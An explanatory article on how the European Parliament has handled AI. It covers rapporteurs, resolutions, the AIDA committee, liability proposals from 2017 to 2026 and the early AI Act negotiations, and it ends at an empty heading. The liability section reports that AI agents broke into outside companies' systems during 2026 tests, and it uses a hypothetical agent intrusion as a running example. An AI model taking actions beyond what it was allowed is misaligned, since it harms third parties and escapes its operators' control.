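# European Parliament leaders on AI: rapporteurs, committees and the AI Act

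## How the Parliament acts on AI: rapporteurs, resolutions and advisers

The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union. Its 720 members, known as MEPs, share the power to pass EU laws with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. An MEP who wants to influence the law on artificial intelligence can therefore try to amend the Commission's proposals or persuade a majority of MEPs to ask the Commission for a new one.

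MEPs sit in political groups made up of like-minded parties from different countries. The largest is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), followed by the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Renew Europe is the liberal group, and Greens/EFA brings together greens and regionalists. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) sit to the right of the EPP, as Identity and Democracy (ID) did until 2024. The Left sits at the opposite end of the chamber. Committees do most of the detailed work, and the three that matter most for AI are legal affairs (JURI), internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), and civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE).

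### From first draft to final vote

Under rules that took effect in July 2024, the Parliament's President can refer a bill to up to three committees, according to a briefing by EPRS (2024), the Parliament's research service. The committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's text on the file and leads its negotiations. If two committees share a file, they appoint co-rapporteurs. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file for the group and negotiates the wording with the rapporteur. Renew Europe (2022), for instance, had Andrus Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia, shadow a report on AI by Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP.

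A rapporteur's great advantage is writing the first draft. Other MEPs table amendments to it, and the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs try to merge the competing ones into "compromise amendments". Once the committee adopts a compromise, every amendment it covers lapses, so a group that stays out of the negotiations can lose its points without a separate vote on them. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), the minutes of the committee handling Voss's report, shows that members voted remotely between nine and ten in the morning and adopted all the compromises, so the amendments covered by those compromises lapsed.

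The committee's text then goes to the plenary, where every MEP can vote. A resolution needs no further steps after that vote, but a bill normally also goes through a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the Parliament's team, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording. The Parliament and the Council must then each approve the result.

The AI Act went through this longer process, with Brando Benifei (S&D, Italy) as co-rapporteur for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache (Renew, Romania) for LIBE. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring or police use in investigations, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

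### Asking the Commission for a law

A legislative report amends a bill, and the changes that survive the trilogue become law. MEPs adopt an own-initiative resolution unprompted, to take a position or make a request, and it neither amends a bill nor binds anyone. The European Parliament's Rules of Procedure cover legislative reports in Rule 51 and own-initiative reports in Rule 55.

Rule 47 covers a more formal kind of request, which the Parliament has the right to make under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (EUR-Lex, *Article 225*, 2016). A majority of all MEPs, not just of those voting, must back the request. The Parliament had 705 seats in 2020, so 353 members had to vote in favour, and being absent had the same effect as voting no. The Commission must then submit a proposal or tell the Parliament why it will not. The article sets no deadline and does not oblige the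 Commission to use the Parliament's wording.

MEPs have long thought this too little. The European Parliament complained that, between 2011 and 2019, most of its formal requests had led to no appropriate proposal and the Commission had generally missed its deadlines. In March 2026 MEPs approved a revised Framework Agreement, the pact that governs relations between the two institutions. A summary by the European Parliament lists better follow-up to Article 225 requests among the gains. Under the new text, the Parliament can also call on the Commission to revise or withdraw existing laws, according to Wahl (2026), in *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement*. A paper from the Council of the EU (2026) reports that national governments' delegations insisted on the balance between the institutions and named the Article 225 follow-up as one of their worries. The treaty has not changed, so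 the Commission can still refuse the Parliament's requests.

MEPs formally requested AI legislation from the Commission on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on ethics. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, drafted it for JURI, and the foreign affairs, transport, IMCO and LIBE committees gave opinions, according to the title page of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). MEPs wanted a regulation aimed mainly at high-risk technologies. According to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), developers would have to submit such systems for assessment, and an independent public body in each member state would issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that passed. Users would have a right to know when they were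 dealing with an AI system and a right to redress.

It is hard to say how far this influenced the Commission. It had published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, eight months before the vote, so it was already working on its own rules. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act also reserved the heavy duties for high-risk systems, but contained no ethics certificate.

### Five resolutions from 2020 and 2021

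García del Blanco's text was one of several resolutions that MEPs adopted in the year before the Commission's proposal and the months after it. The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Subject | Rapporteur | Group | Committee | Vote | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Oct 2020 | Ethics | Ibán García del Blanco | S&D | JURI | 559–44–88 | A regulation with compulsory assessment of high-risk AI |
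| 20 Oct 2020 | Intellectual property | Stéphane Séjourné | Renew | JURI | 612–66–12 | Rights for people and companies only, no legal personality for AI |
| 20 Jan 2021 | Military and state use | Gilles Lebreton | ID | JURI | 364–274–52 | Meaningful human control, a ban on "killer robots" |
| 19 May 2021 | Education, culture, audiovisual | Sabine Verheyen | EPP | Culture and education | 623–12–61 | Full respect for fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination |
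| 6 Oct 2021 | Criminal law | Petar Vitanov | S&D | LIBE | 377–248–62 | A ban on biometric mass surveillance |

Of the five texts, only the one on ethics contained a formal Article 225 request, although Voss's liability resolution of the same day also contained one. MEPs voted almost unanimously on schools and nearly so on copyright, but they split on the military and the police.

On copyright, MEPs distinguished human creations made with AI's help from works generated by an AI system in the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020). They refused to give AI legal personality, saying it could discourage human creators, and reserved rights for natural or legal persons who had created a work lawfully. Verheyen's text, the European Parliament's *L’intelligence artificielle dans les domaines de l’éducation, de la culture*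 (2021), puts dignity, privacy and the protection of personal data first among the conditions for using AI in education and culture.

In the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* (2021), MEPs insisted on a ban on "killer robots", meaning weapons that can attack without meaningful human control. But they accepted that autonomous weapons could be lawful as a last resort and under strict human control. A human had to be able to correct, halt or disable a system at all times, and the person responsible for a decision had to be identifiable. On civil uses of AI, they called for a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities, meaning the rating of citizens as a means of restricting their rights.

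The criminal law resolution caused the open fight. *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (European Parliament, 2021) sets out its demands on biometric surveillance, which varied in strength. MEPs wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition of features such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice in publicly accessible spaces. They asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. They wanted to abolish private face databases, such as the one run by the company Clearview AI. They also wanted the Commission to stop any police processing of biometric data that led to mass surveillance in public areas, if necessary by taking member states to court. For AI more broadly, they called for a compulsory fundamental rights assessment before any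 police force or court used a system, and for a human to make every decision with legal effect.

The EPP voted against, with seven exceptions, while S&D, Renew and the Greens voted unanimously in favour, according to Rogal (2021) in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*. The EPP had roughly 180 seats, so some 70 of the 248 votes against must have come from elsewhere. The day before, MEPs had rejected amendments from some EPP members that would have deleted the call for a ban, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

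Both camps accepted that AI can help the police and that fundamental rights limit its use. They disagreed about whether the technology was good enough to be trusted with people's liberty. Vitanov told the plenary about people who had lost social benefits through faulty AI tools or been arrested after a wrong facial match, and said the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that a camera would not detect radicalisation and that automation was no substitute for police funding and community workers. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member of the EPP, warned against giving up AI's benefits in order to avoid its harms. The best case for that side came from Ylva Johansson, then the home affairs commissioner, who credited AI with helping in the swift capture of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R.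 de Vries and denied that Europe had to choose between rights and lives. Vitanov's complaint was that the tools pick out the wrong people, but neither his cases, which he got from campaigning organisations, nor one successful arrest shows how often that happens.

MEPs have kept using such resolutions since the AI Act became law. In March 2026 they adopted Voss's resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Cineuropa's *The European Parliament sends a clear message*. In May 2026 they adopted one on AI in trade policy, on which Benifei led the work, by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026).

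### AIDA, a committee without a bill

AI falls within nearly every committee's field, and the Parliament uses special committees for such subjects. A special committee can hold hearings, gather evidence and make recommendations. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*, it cannot adopt legislative texts, and its term is limited to twelve months unless the plenary extends it.

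Parliament created the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) in June 2020, by 574 votes to 41 with 72 abstentions. Its 33 members had to analyse the effect of AI on the EU economy, examine the difficulties of deploying it, study other countries' strategies and send the standing committees a roadmap. The mandate leaned towards the economy. The summary in the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) mentions "business value and economic growth" but not fundamental rights. The members elected Tudorache chair on 23 September 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache elected chairman of European Parliament special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020), and Voss became rapporteur.

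In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), Voss noted that only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. He called the global technology race "a fight for survival" and warned that the EU could become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". He was relaxed about the dangers of AI itself, writing that most systems in use were almost or completely free of risk and that only a very small number of uses required regulation. He treated superintelligence as speculation and described current AI as able to solve tasks only in niches such as chess or facial recognition, a description that general-purpose models have since made obsolete. The draft also put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at 11 billion euros, which it compared to China's GDP, but the final text changed "billion" to "trillion".

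Progressive groups objected to the narrative that Europe was falling behind (Bertuzzi, 2022, *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*). Six weeks before the committee's vote, only the first chapter of Axel Voss's report and parts of the second were technically complete. According to Mangin in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report debated*, Voss complained that the same points kept coming back, including data protection and whether to mention China by name. Ansip wanted to leave law enforcement out of the report. Pernando Barrena of The Left thought the safeguards for democracy were still too weak, and Geert Bourgeois of the ECR worried about burdening small companies.

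Each side made concessions. The negotiators replaced the "digital colony" warning with language about working with like-minded democracies. They also dropped Voss's calls to reform the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the centre and left would not accept them. Voss kept the emphasis on AI's benefits, along with passages on police uses and on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The report left out facial recognition. Some colleagues suspected Voss of using the report to influence the AI Act. Several parliamentary officials played down the link when Bertuzzi wrote about it, since a report of this kind sends only a political message.

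The case for competitiveness remained, in milder words. In the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), MEPs said that the EU lagged behind China and the US, so others, often undemocratic, might write future technical standards. They wanted the EU to set those standards for the world. Their roadmap to 2030 included more money for research, 5G in all urban areas and a preference for regulations, which apply directly in every member state. They wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than always regulating AI as a technology. In a press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, Tudorache took a position that both camps could accept, saying that Europe's competitiveness would depend on its rules and that those rules had to match its values.

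AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The European Parliament's minutes show that the two opponents came from The Left and the abstentions from ID and the ECR. The plenary adopted it on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Every EPP member who took part and all but one of the Socialists voted in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The Left supplied 26 of the 34 votes against, and 51 of the 54 ECR members who voted abstained. The groups that had attacked Voss's draft in the autumn thus voted for his report in the spring, which suggests that the redrafting was substantive.

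AIDA's mandate ended the day after the committee vote. Tudorache and Benifei, who had both sat on AIDA, were by then co-rapporteurs on the AI Act, and they brought much of the committee's argument to that work. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer compared the narratives about AI in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that they hardly changed, even after the release of ChatGPT. Their study appears in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CAIS, a German institute for internet research.

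### Advisers inside the Parliament

Most MEPs are not engineers, and both the Commission and the companies MEPs want to regulate have far more technical staff. This is partly why the Parliament keeps its own advisers. EPRS writes briefings and studies for all members. The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) consists of MEPs who choose scientific subjects for deeper study, and its secretariat is part of EPRS. STOA had taken up AI before the 2019 election, according to its *AI-related activities*. It also exchanges work with similar bodies in other parliaments through a network called EPTA.

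Rapporteurs use this material, or at least cite it. Voss listed fourteen EPRS studies at the head of his AIDA draft, along with nine from the departments that serve the committees. One of them, a June 2020 study of the GDPR's effect on AI, concluded that companies can use AI in ways consistent with the GDPR, but that the law gives them too little guidance on how. Both Voss, who wanted to reform the GDPR, and the colleagues who blocked him could have cited part of that conclusion in support.

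More recent studies look at the Parliament's own work. STOA's *EU civic engagement* (2026), published in May, examines digital and AI tools that could help citizens take part in EU policymaking. It concludes that such tools can make lawmaking more responsive and effective if they are designed well, and the options it offers start with governance, before any choice of technology. STOA held a workshop on the subject on 9 June. The European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026), which introduced the workshop, noted that many Europeans still find Brussels distant and hard to follow.

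Another study for the Parliament looked at software for the people who draft and check laws. Its researchers mapped 29 digital tools and examined 11 cases in detail, inside and outside the EU, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Study examines digital tools to support legislative work in European countries*. Some of the tools were still experimental.

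## Who pays for harm done by AI: from robots in 2017 to AI agents in 2026

The Parliament's oldest demand on AI is for rules on compensation for harm. MEPs first asked the Commission for them in February 2017, and some were asking again in October 2026. The argument has always been about what an injured person should have to prove, and against whom.

Fault-based liability is the ordinary rule in national law. The injured person must prove that someone acted carelessly or on purpose, that there was damage, and that the conduct caused it. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes, even if they were careful. Product liability is a form of strict liability for manufacturers. The EU has had rules on it since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The injured person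 does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

Two invented cases help compare the proposals. In the first, a delivery company's robot, which keeps learning from its own trips, swerves on the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. In the second, a company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, when the agent breaks into the computers of a firm not involved in the test.

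Under the law in force in early December 2026, the pedestrian can sue the delivery company for carelessness or the manufacturer for a defect. Both claims are difficult because the evidence is in the robot's logs, and the manufacturer can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and picked up the dangerous behaviour later. The 2024 update, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, should help because it treats software as a product, takes a product's ability to learn into account and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. But it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also would not help the firm in the break-in case, since only natural persons can claim under it and an agent still in testing may never have been on the market. The firm would have to prove carelessness under national law.

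### Electronic persons

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, had taught classics and held several ministries before she became an MEP in 2014. In 2015 the legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics, which delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. She chaired the group and was rapporteur. She told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that the cornerstone of the work was RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project she had come across at a workshop. The committee approved her report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

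The resolution itself, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), recommends compulsory insurance for autonomous robots, on the model of car insurance, and a fund to pay victims when no insurance applies. MEPs left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", under which the person best able to reduce the risk would be liable. They also listed options for the Commission to study. One of these, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause, drew most of the attention. The argument for it runs through the resolution's recitals:

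1. Robots can now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions".
2. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it is simply a tool of its manufacturer, owner or user.
3. Ordinary liability rules work when a court can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it.
4. Product liability covers manufacturing defects, but a robot that learns may do unforeseeable harm without having one.
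5. Some victims will therefore be unable to identify anyone who has to compensate them.
6. If the robot were itself a person in law, it could owe the compensation.

The claim that victims would have nobody to pursue does not follow from the earlier steps. In the same recitals, MEPs conceded that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability does not depend on anyone having foreseen the harm, so a legislator can name the person who pays. The last step also has a practical problem, because a robot owns nothing. Any compensation would come from what humans had paid into its fund or insurance, and the new status would add little except another defendant.

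Delvaux was cautious about electronic personality. She had told Weng that the urgent problems were self-driving cars and drones, and that "e-personality" could be an option "later, in a second step". The resolution states that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human. According to The Parliament Magazine, she began her presentation of the report to the plenary by saying that robots were not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such. In the same debate Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, argued against both strict liability and electronic personality. She said that if all the responsibility went to robots or manufacturers, people would have no reason to be active and responsible users, and companies would be less willing to take risks.

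The best-known attack came a year later, in April 2018, when more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission that the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2018). The signatories objected that the resolution rested on "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable and self-learning robots are, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also argued that if a robot's status followed that of a natural person, the robot might acquire rights, which would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. If it followed that of a company, they argued, humans would have to represent and direct the robot.

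The worry about rights arises only if the law treats robots like natural persons, which Delvaux had ruled out a year before the letter. Her statement does not address the complaint, reported by Gizmodo Australia, that manufacturers would escape liability. The resolution gave some grounds for that complaint, because another of its options was to limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. MEPs did insist that, except for property damage, victims should never get less compensation because a machine had caused the harm. But if a robot's fund ran out and everyone who had paid into it had limited liability, someone would still have to pay the rest.

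### What the plenary removed

The Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules on robotics on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to its press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). A summary in the Parliament's Legislative Observatory, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), instead gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), confirm that 396 to 123 was the final vote. The other figures are from a separate vote on the word "strictly" in the recital that says humans could be strictly liable for a robot's acts. Because the resolution was a formal request for legislation, it needed a majority of all 751 members, and it received 20 more votes than it needed.

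According to the minutes, an amendment to delete the electronic-person status failed narrowly, by 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions. The recital saying that traditional rules would not suffice for autonomous robots passed easily, by 547 to 45. The split over the status cut across political groups. According to records collected by Parltrack, German Greens and Polish ECR members voted for deletion, while the EPP's German members favoured it by 16 to 12 and its Polish members opposed it by 20 to 1.

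The plenary did remove other passages. It rejected, by 328 votes to 286, a call for a debate on new employment models and social systems, including a possible basic income. It also removed a clause from the committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, that listed among the options for the Commission to study a way for consumers to claim jointly against the makers of faulty intelligent machines. The EPP and the liberal group, ALDE, had asked for separate votes on both. Delvaux blamed "the right-wing coalition of ALDE, EPP and ECR" for refusing to look at the effect on jobs. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* described her as embittered. For injured people, though, losing the clause on joint claims probably mattered more, because it dealt with the cost of suing a large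 manufacturer.

The 2017 scheme would have compensated the pedestrian through insurance, or through the fund if there was no insurance. Neither depended on creating electronic persons. The firm whose computers the agent entered would probably have received nothing, because MEPs designed the insurance scheme for categories of robots and defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", which excludes an agent made only of software.

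Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, had told MEPs in the debate that EU safety and data protection laws already applied to robots, and that the Commission was consulting on liability and evaluating the product liability rules. The Commission did not propose the directive MEPs had asked for. In April 2018 it published an AI strategy along with a staff paper on liability, and in 2019 an expert group it had appointed advised that autonomous systems did not need legal personality.

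### Strict liability with a ceiling

By 2020 the Parliament had also dropped the idea of legal personality for AI. On 20 October 2020, MEPs adopted Axel Voss's resolution on a civil liability regime for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution starts from the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. Voss annexed a complete draft regulation, whose articles the Commission could have copied.

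He placed the new duties on operators and left manufacturers mainly to the product liability rules. A "frontend operator" has some control over the risks of running a system and benefits from its use, like the delivery company. A "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support, which might describe the company that maintains the robot's software. An injured person can usually find the operator more easily than the programmer, and the operator decides whether and where to use the system.

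Operators of high-risk systems, which an annex would list, would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If several people were hurt in the same operation and their claims together exceeded the cap, each would receive proportionately less. Caps make a new risk easier to insure, but victims bear any loss above them unless they can recover it under some other law.

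Operators of all other AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not. An operator could do this by showing either that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates, or that the system had been switched on without its knowledge despite reasonable precautions.

So the pedestrian's position would depend on whether delivery robots were on the list. If they were, the operator or its insurer would pay, and €2 million is more than enough for a broken leg. If they were not, a delivery company that could prove it had taken care would owe nothing. The firm that suffered the break-in would do better than under the 2017 resolution, because Voss's text covered virtual as well as physical activity and protected companies' property. It would have had a claim against whoever was running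 the agent. If the agent were not on the list, the developer would have to prove that it had taken proper care, for instance in isolating the test. If it were listed, the claim would be certain but capped at €1 million, which may not cover the damage from a serious intrusion.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to address the problem, but it did not adopt Voss's solution. One, on product liability, became the 2024 update. The other, the AI Liability Directive, kept fault as the basis of a claim and included two procedural devices meant to make fault easier to prove.

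The first device, disclosure, let a person ask a court to order the release of relevant evidence about a high-risk AI system. The person first had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible and make a reasonable attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

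The other was a presumption of causation, aimed at systems so opaque that nobody can show why they produced a particular output. The claimant had to establish that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach could reasonably be thought to have influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found that causal link excessively difficult to prove.

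Suppose the delivery robot counted as high-risk and the company had ignored a duty to have a human supervise it. The pedestrian could have obtained the logs and shown that supervision was missing, without having to explain what happened inside the robot's software. If the company had complied with every duty, the pedestrian would have lost, whereas under Voss's strict liability the company would have paid. The proposal would have helped the firm in the break-in case less. The firm could have sued, since the proposal covered companies, but an agent under test would probably not have been a high-risk system, so the firm could not have used the disclosure rule. It would still have had to prove a breach of duty, with most of the evidence on the developer's servers.

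Voss became rapporteur for this weaker law too. JURI asked EPRS, Parliament's research service, to examine the Commission's impact assessment. The resulting study, by the law professor Philipp Hacker, appeared in September 2024. Hacker found that the Commission had not examined strict liability thoroughly enough. He recommended a mixture of strict and fault-based rules and, eventually, a regulation on liability for all software. He also recommended widening the scope to include general-purpose AI, a change that would have mattered most to the firm with the hacked computers.

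The directive met opposition while Voss was still gathering views. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the ECR who was drafting IMCO's opinion, thought it premature and unnecessary. His side had a reasonable case, since the new product liability rules were not yet in use and nobody knew how large a gap they would leave. National governments were also reluctant. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Voss called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and blamed industry lobbying.

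### The calls to bring it back

In 2026, AI agents got into outside companies' systems during tests, which reopened the argument over liability. Much of the Parliament's debate on global AI governance on 22 October was about the abandoned directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

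Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where nobody doubts that the manufacturer should pay. The comparison fits the delivery robot, which EU law already treats much like a charger. It fits the agent less well, because nobody has bought the agent and the victim is a company. Her demand that the law cover testing is meant to address that situation, but how much it would help the company depends on the standard of liability. Under strict liability, the company would have to prove only the break-in and its losses. If the Commission simply revived its 2022 text, as Agius Saliba asked, the company would also have to prove carelessness.

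Brando Benifei has made the legal case most clearly. He argues that the AI Act contains no general system of civil liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). A fine under the Act can punish a company, but it does not compensate the person or business the company harmed. He also says that fault and causation are still hard to prove after the withdrawal, especially when a system makes its own decisions. He is plainly right about the break-in, but the 2024 product liability rules weaken his argument in the pedestrian's case, at least for claims against the manufacturer.

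Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, said that Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. She argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, that parts of it were not yet in force, and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. This may be a good argument about how much regulation companies can bear, but it doesn't address Benifei's point about fines.

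Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, replied that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" in the Council, with no agreement in sight, and that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules covered certain aspects of liability. The Council's reluctance explains why the proposal failed, and another proposal may well fail for the same reason. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, went further at a summit in Dublin that month, saying repeatedly that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. However, the Act is designed to prevent harm such as a break-in, not to settle who pays for it.

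Voss still wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause, as he did in 2020. In the October debate he included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime, which is different from reviving the directive he once steered. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak were among the MEPs who saw gaps in the law after the agent incidents. On liability, Voss is closer to the Socialists and Greens than to Kokalari, a member of his own group who led the Parliament's work on amending the AI Act.

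## Negotiating the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The Parliament took almost three years to negotiate the AI Act. MEPs spent the first seven months arguing about which committee should lead.

When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, the internal market committee, IMCO, took the file provisionally. An early edition of the parliamentary briefing *Artificial intelligence act* names Brando Benifei as the only rapporteur. By October several other committees were objecting, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). They had reason to object, because the proposal dealt mostly with product safety, which is IMCO's field, but also set limits on police surveillance, which belongs to the civil liberties committee, LIBE. On 1 December the leaders of the political groups put the two committees jointly in charge, as Table.Media reported the next day. Dragoș Tudorache, then chair of AIDA,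 became LIBE's rapporteur.

Three other committees obtained more than the usual right to give an opinion, according to Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023). The legal affairs committee, JURI, had exclusive competence over the articles on information for users, human oversight, transparency and codes of conduct, so the lead committees had to accept its amendments to those articles without a vote. The industry committee had the same power over accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and help for small companies. The culture committee had a say in which systems counted as high-risk. The lead committees' final report, European Parliament (2023), names the rapporteurs as Axel Voss for JURI, Eva Maydell for industry and Marcel Kolaja for culture. Voss was also one of the EPP's two shadow rapporteurs.

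### The draft of April 2022

The Commission had sorted AI systems by use. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed as high-risk the safety components of products such as cars and medical devices, and systems used in eight listed areas, including law enforcement. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on testing, data quality and human oversight before going on sale. Chatbots and deepfakes would face lighter transparency requirements, and all other systems would face no new rules.

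Benifei and Tudorache kept this structure. Their draft report, European Parliament (2022), has 309 amendments and contains only "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree". They added a ban on predictive policing of individuals, which they said "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence" (Computer Weekly, *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*). They expanded the high-risk list to include systems that influence voters or count votes, shape children's development, sort patients by urgency or decide who gets health and life insurance. They also wanted public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use, and people to have a legal remedy when a system infringes their rights. Under their draft, the Commission could step in when an infringement affected three or more countries.

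Some of the changes favoured industry. The Commission had asked for "error-free" datasets, but the rapporteurs made this a goal that developers should meet as far as they can.

The draft did not change the Commission's proposal on police facial recognition. Benifei and many of the shadow rapporteurs had publicly backed a full ban, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*. The lack of a ban in the draft suggests that Benifei and Tudorache had not yet settled the question.

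### The groups and their shadow rapporteurs

Most groups named one shadow rapporteur for each lead committee. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, gives the full list:

- EPP: Deirdre Clune and Axel Voss
- S&D: Petar Vitanov
- Renew: Svenja Hahn
- Greens/EFA: Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak
- ECR: Rob Rooken and Kosma Złotowski
- ID: Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison
- The Left: Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná

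The political groups split over facial recognition as they had in the 2021 vote on AI in criminal law. Vitanov, Hahn, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak spoke for groups that already opposed biometric mass surveillance. When the two committees first debated the draft in May 2022, S&D members announced amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces. The EPP opposed a full ban.

The practical dispute was over "real-time remote biometric identification", which compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a database. The Commission had proposed banning police from using it in public places, except for a few purposes. Exceptions are easy to defend in cases such as a kidnapped child or an imminent attack. But the cameras must scan everyone's face to find one person, so a city that wants to use the exception needs the same equipment as a city that watches everyone.

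The groups were closer on which systems should count as high-risk. In the May 2022 debate, Voss wanted to focus on autonomous systems and warned against hindering AI's development. Clune said that companies and academics found some definitions hard to interpret. Tudorache answered that a narrow definition of AI would leave gaps, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

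A year later they reached a compromise that gave each side something. The list grew again, to include the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users. But a listed system would count as high-risk only if it also posed a "significant" risk of harm, judged by factors such as the harm's severity, duration and likelihood. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the authorities, who had three months to object, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament*. If the provider put the system on the market before then and turned out to be wrong, it could face a penalty. The test was a real concession to the EPP, because the Commission's proposal treated every listed system as high-risk, however trivial its task.

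### ChatGPT and the foundation model

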